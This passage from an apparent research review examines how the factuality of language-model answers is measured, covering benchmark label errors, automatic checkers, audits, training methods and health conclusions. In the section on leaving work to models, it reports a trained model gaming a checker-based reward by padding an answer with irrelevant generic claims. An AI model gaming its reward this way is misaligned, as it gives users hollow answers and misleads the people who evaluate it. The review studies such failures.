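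Four language models then labelled every item and gave their reasons. At least one model disagreed with the published label on 40% of the items. Three more models judged whether the reasoning covered the whole statement, matched the verdict, and was sound at each step. A person reviewed an item only if all three judges approved, which left 344 items (19.7%) for human review.

Five of the researchers inspected the items, two per item, at about four minutes each. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable. After a second round to correct their own mistakes, they had found 117 mislabelled items (6.7% of the 1,749), 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%) and 68 where the model was wrong after all.

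| Kind of ambiguity | Share of ambiguous items | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document doesn't give a person's full name, and the statement does |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A key word is vague or has several meanings |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3 and the statement 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

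In the first round, the two inspectors agreed on only 52.4% of the items. These were hard cases, since an item reached the inspectors only if a model had disputed its label with an argument that three judges accepted. The figure is therefore not comparable to agreement figures for whole datasets.

Nobody inspected the other 1,405 items, so any benchmark mistake that all four models shared remains uncorrected, and 6.7% is a minimum for this collection. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their combined 16% to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and balanced the items before checking them.

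The published counts imply that more than half of the 117 corrections changed "not supported" to "supported". In the part drawn from AggreFact-CNN, only 21 of the 47 items labelled "not supported" kept that label. Annotators who mostly err by overlooking evidence would produce this pattern, but models that lean towards "supported" would also find more errors of this kind than of the opposite kind. WiCE did better, with 10 of its 100 items ambiguous and little sign of mislabelling, perhaps because Kamoi and colleagues had already dropped the claims their workers disagreed on.

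The corrections changed the ranking of checkers. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for this task, had ranked second, ahead of much larger general-purpose models, but fell to fifth.

| Checker | Macro-F1 with the original labels | Macro-F1 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
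| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

The difference in rank means little, since half a point separates fourth from fifth. The change relative to o1 is larger, from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 points behind.

Some of that change may come from the method. Every corrected label matches an answer from at least one of the four screening models, and the ambiguous items were removed from the test after such a model's answer differed from the published label. Both steps favour any checker whose answers tend to match those of the four. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them. The scores on the ambiguous items are consistent with this effect. MiniCheck scored 31 and o1 scored 9, while random guessing would score around 50. Seo and colleagues suggest that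 the scores are low because benchmarks label unclear cases differently. A simpler explanation is that these items were in the set because a strong model's answer had differed from the published label. Inspecting a random sample of the items where no model's answer differed from the label would show how much the ranking depends on the selection.

MiniCheck is weak when checking a claim requires combining evidence or doing calculations. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, it scored 59, while o1 scored 75 with nine worked examples in the prompt. Small checkers can improve at this. When Seo and colleagues added 25,200 synthetic multi-step examples to an 8-billion-parameter model's training data, its CoverBench score rose from 58.5 to 66.

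### Finding the passage and ignoring the rest

In October 2026, Niwa and colleagues published a test that varies what the checker is given. Their Japanese benchmark has 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to 85 questions. Nearly half of the questions have answers that can change, so each label holds as of a recorded date. The annotators could use only pages from domains chosen in advance, such as those of ministries, universities and newspapers. Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites because a checker might have found the verdict there.

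They then ran six models on the 1,738 claims that could be judged. Four were open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which is the only commercial model in these studies from 2026. The models labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. Random guessing would score 0.31.

| What the model received with the claim | Four open models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
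|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44–0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage the annotators quoted | 0.69–0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A long extract from that page | 0.57–0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46–0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

A small open model labels about as well as a commercial one when it is given the deciding passage. The two differ when they have to find that passage among the extracts. Real use is harder still, because the extracts may not include the right passage, as they always did in this test.

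The open models also did badly when they saw the claim in context. Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer to the prompt, and told the models to use them only to work out what the claim referred to. LLM-jp-4, one of the open models, went from labelling 54% of claims as supported to 93%, apparently because it treated the rest of the answer as evidence. The two commercial models changed far less. Kamoi and colleagues' advice to keep subclaims short and show their context therefore suits human annotators and stronger models, but is risky with a small checker.

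All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was 67% accurate on direct answers and 77% accurate on supplementary claims. The gap was statistically significant for only three models, but it affects the claims that matter most to readers.

Some misses may not be real errors, because a single annotator's evidence can decide a label in this benchmark, and a cautious model can lose points for agreeing with the majority. Even so, every model scores well below the 94% agreement that people reached when they could see the quoted passage, although macro-F1 is a harsher measure than plain agreement.

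### An audit of VeriScore

VeriScore is a checker from 2024 that extracts the verifiable claims from an answer and compares each with ten web search results. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used it to compare training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, and in October 2026 they published a human audit of its labels. Two of them independently judged 300 extracted claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They were to judge from the search results, not their own knowledge. They agreed that 24 of the 300 weren't claims. For instance, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and marked them supported.

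The two annotators gave the same support label to 203 claims. Among these, they agreed with VeriScore on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The published figures imply that about 80 of the 203 were rejections, so the true rate for rejections could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%. A "supported" label from VeriScore is therefore much more reliable than an "unsupported" one. Because VeriScore wrongly rejects more claims than it wrongly accepts, its estimates of precision are too low.

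The rates leave out the 58 claims on which the annotators disagreed, where no checker could have matched both. VeriScore agreed with the annotators' shared labels on 84% of the remaining claims, but that figure doesn't carry over to ordinary output because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones.

The error rates also don't carry over to another source. When Amatya and colleagues reran the same judging model with the subject's Wikipedia article in place of the web, the annotators confirmed 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections. Precision for the longer biographies fell by about 20 points, and the training methods swapped places in the ranking. Even with the procedure unchanged, two runs extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the responses.

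### What to leave to a model

Model labels are good enough to rank systems that differ widely, provided that the systems answer the same questions and one checker scores them all against the same source. The labels can't reliably rank systems that differ by only a few points, because changing the source or the splitter can reverse the order.

To report a level of precision, people need to check a sample of both accepted and rejected subclaims, from the same kind of text and the same source. Suppose a checker accepts 35% of subclaims, and people confirm 97% of the acceptances and overturn 35% of the rejections. The corrected precision is 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 57%. If people check 400 rejections, the uncertainty from the rejected subclaims is about three points. At the rates FActScore and Niwa and colleagues paid per label, those 400 checks would cost between $40 and $1,000, which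 is worth paying to avoid publishing a figure that is 20 points too low.

A checker that errs mostly in one direction can also reduce how much people need to check. If an audit shows that people confirm nearly all of its acceptances, they can concentrate on its rejections. This suits an editor who wants to avoid deleting good statements. A lawyer or doctor who mainly fears missing a false statement needs to know how many unsupported subclaims the checker accepts, and should have a person read the most important subclaims it accepted. A person also needs to check verdicts on whole sentences or answers, because small error rates on subclaims add up quickly under the conjunctive rule.

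People also have to make the benchmarks that test the checkers, though models can help them find suspect labels. Seo and colleagues' screening cut the amount people had to read by four fifths. People still need to make the final decision, because in 68 of the 344 cases the model had produced a convincing argument for the wrong label.

Training a model to score well with a checker is the riskiest use, because the model can earn reward by exploiting any gap in the checker. In one of the methods Amatya and colleagues reran, the reward depended mostly on the number and share of supported claims. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the trained model responded that it had no information and then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality and 0 for relevance. Models not trained on this reward padded their biographies about as often, so the training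 may not have caused the padding, but it did not discourage it.

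## What the labels show about the factuality of model outputs

### Findings from 2023

The first large sets of human labels for long answers date from 2023, and newer models have since replaced all the systems they describe. Min and colleagues had people check what share of the subclaims in model-written biographies Wikipedia supported. PerplexityAI averaged only 71.5%, though it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia article. ChatGPT averaged 58.3% and InstructGPT 42.5%.

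The precision of ChatGPT's biographies fell steeply for less famous people. PerplexityAI uses search, but its precision also halved between the best-known and the most obscure people. Earlier studies of short questions, in contrast, had found that models with access to documents performed well on rare subjects.

All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest two reasons. Widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, tend to come first, and early errors may lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues planted an error in the opening sentence and found that the later sentences were no less accurate, which favours the first reason.

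In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues sent each of the four AI search engines 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Crowd workers judged the citations and also rated how helpful each answer seemed.

| Search engine | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
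| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The widely quoted average of 51.5% depends heavily on YouChat, which often gave no citations. The other three engines averaged 65%. Support was also lower for questions that no single web page answers. It averaged 44% for the Oxford essay questions, compared with 63% for Google searches with a short answer.

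The engines with the least accurate citations got the best ratings for helpfulness, with a correlation of −0.96. This is based on only four averages, and the ratings differ by less than 0.3 points, so it may not hold for other engines. It is still plausible, as proposed, that copying closely from sources made Bing Chat's citations accurate but its answers less relevant. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

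In Factcheck-Bench, with its deliberately error-prone selection of ChatGPT answers, 61 of the 94 (65%) contained errors.

### Human labels for newer models

In 2025, Wan and colleagues published labels for answers by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 to 100 questions from five existing collections. The annotators checked the claims in these answers against web pages, starting from an automatic checker's verdicts, which may have influenced their judgments. They found 76% of the claims supported, but the share varied greatly with the kind of question.

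| Questions | Claims per answer | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 9.4 | 46% | 24% | 11% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 10.6 | 74% | 9% | 13% |
| LongFact, on concepts and objects | 26.7 | 85% | 4% | 9% |
| ExpertQA, on specialist subjects | 16.5 | 86% | 1% | 5% |
| HelloBench, with essays and advice | 23.9 | 89% | 2% | 8% |

The label shares for biographies add up to only 84%, even counting the rarer labels that the table omits. The most likely reason is that answers without claims, such as refusals, count as zero in the averages. Excluding these answers would raise the supported share to about 55%, close to ChatGPT's 58% in 2023. But the sample covers only 20 people and the reference was the web instead of Wikipedia, so the similar figures don't show that models had failed to improve.

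Sources refuted nearly two thirds of the unsupported claims in biographies, compared with about one in six in the essays and advice. A biography consists mostly of dates, posts and places, and sources often give different ones. General advice is harder to refute, so annotators more often find no evidence either way.

Wan and colleagues also used their checker to rank 13 models, and concluded that factuality doesn't strictly follow a model's size. The ranking is odd, and it isn't good evidence about the models because the checker probably ran with different settings for the top seven and the bottom six. GPT-3.5 Turbo came third, well ahead of OpenAI's later reasoning model o1, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat one with 72 billion. Checking an answer cost at least three cents on average for each of the top seven models but only about a third of a cent for each of the bottom six,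 perhaps because the checker did much less searching for the bottom six.

A second set of human labels covers outputs from a model that was given the source material. Metropolitansky and Larson studied summaries of 22 books and answers to 20 questions about a collection of news articles, both written by a model in several steps. Their published accuracy figures imply that about 14% of the claims in the book summaries and 25% of those in the news answers were not fully supported. Some of these claims are overstatements or loose inferences that the source only weakly implies. Nearly half of the labels for the book summaries come from an earlier dataset, whose annotators had already judged the same information faithful.

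### Five attempts to make a model more factual

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tested five published methods for training models to make fewer unsupported statements. The inventors of each method had reported gains, but with different models, questions and checkers. Amatya and colleagues applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They then used VeriScore to check each claim in the model's biographies and its answers to other fact-seeking instructions against ten web search results.

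| Version of the model | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Claims per other answer | Precision, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6 | 35.1% | 29.4 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 26.6 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.1 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 33.1 | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 25.4 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 0.1 | 10.1% |

The true levels are probably higher, since VeriScore rejects many supported claims. But that bias affects every row, and no method clearly beats the original model. FAITH has the highest precision for biographies only because its answers shrank to a sentence or less. Its training rewarded short answers to quiz-like questions, and the model kept giving short answers when asked for biographies.

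The only other significant gain came from FactGRPO, and it appeared only after Amatya and colleagues removed claims that didn't address the prompt. With those claims removed, FactGRPO raised a combined score for precision and the number of supported claims from 0.325 to 0.342 on biographies, far less than the gain FactGRPO's inventors had published.

The comparison shows how easily a reported gain can depend on the test. When Amatya and colleagues repeated each method in something close to its original setting, none of the published results held in full. This doesn't prove that the methods can't work, because the team trained each version once, with smaller budgets than the original papers, and larger models might respond differently.

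### Health conclusions written by AI agents

Jung and colleagues set models the much harder task of answering medical questions in a paragraph, as Cochrane reviewers would. Cochrane reviews pool the available studies on a question and grade how certain the evidence is, and doctors and health agencies rely on them. The main test used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 mini labeled each subclaim as supported, contradicted or not supported by the review's abstract and plain-language summary.

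The models could search the web, but software hid the review, other Cochrane pages and search results published later. For OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the best agent in the first round, 45% of subclaims were supported, 6% were contradicted and 49% were not supported. Its answers covered 32% of the findings in the reviews' conclusions.

The 49% isn't an error rate, because a true statement may be missing from the review's summary. Contradictions are better evidence of error, but the automatic judge may have missed some. In the sample that doctors labelled to test it, 19 of 129 subclaims (15%) contradicted the review, compared with 3% to 8% in the full results. The gap could be chance, since the sample comes from only 13 answers. It could also arise because the doctors had access to the whole review, which may contain contradictions that the summary leaves out.

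In September 2026 Jung and colleagues tested newer models on 185 recent reviews, again with the reviews hidden. GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 44%, compared with 29% for GPT-5.1 in the first round. (Precision here includes a small deduction for contradictions.) The improvement is probably real even though the questions changed, because the open model Kimi K3 scored almost the same in both rounds, 32% and 33%. The other six models in the September round, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored between 26% and 33%.

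When Jung and colleagues submitted the Cochrane authors' own conclusions as answers, these scored 0.95 out of 1 on the combined measure of precision and recall, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41. This rules out the splitter and the judge as the main reason for the low scores. But the Cochrane conclusions were also the answer key, and no human has taken the same test as the models. A team of doctors who wrote a fresh conclusion from the same trials would word and weigh things differently, and might score well below 0.95.

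### Which early patterns have lasted

The effect of fame has probably lasted, though the recent evidence is indirect. Wan and colleagues and Amatya and colleagues both found much lower support for biographies than for other answers, and both chose the people from lists that include many obscure ones. However, biographies also contain more names and dates than other texts, which could explain the lower support. Separating the two explanations requires comparing biographies of famous and obscure people using the same model, prompt and checker.

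Longer texts still tend to be less precise, as Zhao and colleagues found for GPT-4o's biographies. In the health study, longer conclusions were less precise but covered more of the review's findings. The health result is consistent with the pattern Min and colleagues found but doesn't confirm it, because it compares different answers rather than early and late sentences in the same answer.

The most consistent finding is that search doesn't remove errors. Jung and colleagues tested several models with and without search, along with two services that people use for health questions: Google's AI Overview, which appears above search results, and OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians. Each cell in the table gives the share of subclaims that the review supports, then the share it contradicts.

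| System | Without search | With search | With search, review hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 36.9% / 3.9% | 33.4% / 4.3% | 29.7% / 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% / 3.8% | 43.5% / 3.6% | 36.1% / 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.8% / 7.7% | 32.3% / 6.7% | 30.1% / 6.3% |
| o3-deep-research | Not tested | 60.9% / 3.6% | 45.0% / 6.3% |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | 52.4% / 5.5% | Not tested |
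| OpenEvidence | Not tested | 59.8% / 3.0% | Not tested |

For the first three models, search lowered the share of supported subclaims. That alone doesn't mean they made more mistakes. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote longer answers and covered more of the review's conclusions when they could search. The share of contradicted subclaims is a fairer test of whether search prevents errors, and it changed by no more than about one percentage point.

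Some smaller models gained precision with search. Qwen3.5 9B rose from 41% to 52%, but fell to 39% when the software hid the reviews. Most of its gain therefore seems to come from finding the answers in those reviews, which don't exist for a question that nobody has reviewed yet.

Jung and colleagues read 20 records of models at work to find where the errors arose. The model had chosen poor or unsuitable sources in six of them and had made mistakes in drawing a conclusion from its sources in 18. Some models described a treatment as effective after retrieving a review that called the evidence very uncertain, and some gave precise effect sizes that none of their sources contained. This fits the results for book summaries and news answers, where the model had all the material it needed and still wrote unsupported claims.

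Systems also still produced citations in 2024 that didn't support their sentences. In that year's TREC evaluation, human judges found that the cited passage fully supported the answer sentence in only 41% of pairs. This can't show a decline from the 74.5% that Liu and colleagues measured, because the TREC systems were entries in a research exercise, and Liu and colleagues also counted some citations that support a sentence only in combination with others. Walden and colleagues' results for Wikipedia biographies suggest that human writers have this problem too.

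A citation is also weak evidence that a sentence is correct. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI's citations correlated little with factual precision.

### Errors inside mostly correct answers

Most of these errors appear among correct statements, often in the same sentence. The first three examples in the table come from PerplexityAI's 2023 biographies, and the others come from the health study.

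| Kind of error | Generated statement | Reference document |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year | He was its Pitcher of the Week |
| Fact about someone else | William Waldegrave's grandfather was James II | James II was the grandfather of the first Earl Waldegrave |
| Wrong evaluation | *Zero* (2018) was one of an actress's successful films | The film was a commercial failure |
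| Overstated certainty | High-quality evidence shows that the DASH diet reduces cardiovascular disease | The effect on major outcomes is inconclusive, and the certainty of the evidence is low to very low |
| Too general | Programmes for young children with obesity consistently improve activity, diet and knowledge | They may slightly improve health-related quality of life |
| Reversed finding | Early open surgery after a brain haemorrhage brought no significant improvement in survival or recovery | Surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths |

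The wrong details are small and easy to correct once somebody notices them. Of the 13 PerplexityAI statements that a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted, ten had a wrong word, such as a number, date or name. A reader has no reason to suspect the error "Pitcher of the Year", for example, because the award exists and Hacker did pitch in that league.

In the medical answers, the error is more often in how strongly the text states a finding. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's sentence about the DASH diet, which is high in fruit, vegetables and low-fat dairy, names a real diet and field of research, but it misleads the reader about how strong the evidence is.

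The last example is less clear than its label suggests. The statement by o3-deep-research is about early open surgery and names two large trials, while the sentence from the review is about surgery to remove the clot in general. They could both be true if the benefit comes from other kinds of operation. The o3-deep-research statement still misleads a reader who asked about surgery as a whole, but as much by omitting those other operations as by reversing the review's finding.

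It is still unclear how common each kind of failure is. Jung and colleagues read 30 answers to identify the typical failures but don't report counts, and the PerplexityAI sample also has only 30 statements.

Support labels do not reveal some faults, such as irrelevance. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, about two fifths of the long answers contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the prompt. These claims raise precision because they tend to be general, and general statements are easier to support than specific ones. When Amatya and colleagues counted only relevant claims as supported, precision fell by 4 to 7 points for biographies and 11 to 15 points for other answers. Their human audit found that the model judging relevance was too strict, so the real effect is smaller.

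### Why the figures don't fit on one scale

The same outputs can produce very different percentages depending on what researchers count, so comparing these percentages by year may not reveal a real trend.

| Outputs | What researchers count | First figure | Second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's biographies, 2023 | Precision with refusals left out, or counted as zero | 58% | 50% |
| The FAITH version of Llama 3.1 8B, other answers | Precision with answers that make no claims left out, or counted as zero | 78% | 10% |
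| The original Llama 3.1 8B, other answers | All supported claims, or only relevant ones | 62% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1's health conclusions, with search | Subclaims without a contradiction, or whole conclusions without one | 96% | 16% |

As the last row shows, which model looks safer depends on whether one counts subclaims or conclusions. GPT-5.1 contradicted the reviews in 4.3% of its subclaims, against 6.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it wrote about 54 subclaims per conclusion, so few of its conclusions were free of contradictions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote only 19 subclaims per conclusion, and 37% of its conclusions were free of contradictions. Because the choice of unit affects the result, the share of sentences that Liu and colleagues found fully supported can't be compared with a share of subclaims.

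Refusals matter most when models refuse at different rates. InstructGPT answered nearly every request for a biography, while ChatGPT declined 14% and PerplexityAI 9%. If the refusals were mostly about obscure people, leaving them out inflates the scores of ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. The effect is clearer on short questions. On 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a test of isolated facts, the original Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 18% of those it attempted and the FLAME version 21.5%. But FLAME attempted fewer questions and got 32 right in total, compared with 34 for the original.

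Scores can depend more on the reference and the checker than on the model. GPT-4o's biographies had a precision of 78% according to Wan and colleagues' checker, and more than 90% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different names, search methods and splitters, so neither figure reflects GPT-4o's accuracy alone. In Amatya and colleagues' study, changing the reference lowered the scores of the longer biographies by 20 points, which is more than the gap between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI in 2023.

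Prompts matter at least as much. In the human labels for newer models, support ranges from 46% to 89% across five kinds of question, with the same four models and annotators. A company that tests a model on essays and advice will report far fewer errors than one that tests the same model on biographies.

Precision also doesn't measure what an answer omits. In the September 2026 round of the health study, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest precision of the seven models, at 26%, and the highest recall, at 48%. It covered more of the reviews' conclusions than GPT-6.1 Sol did (45%), but also made many more statements that the reviews don't support.
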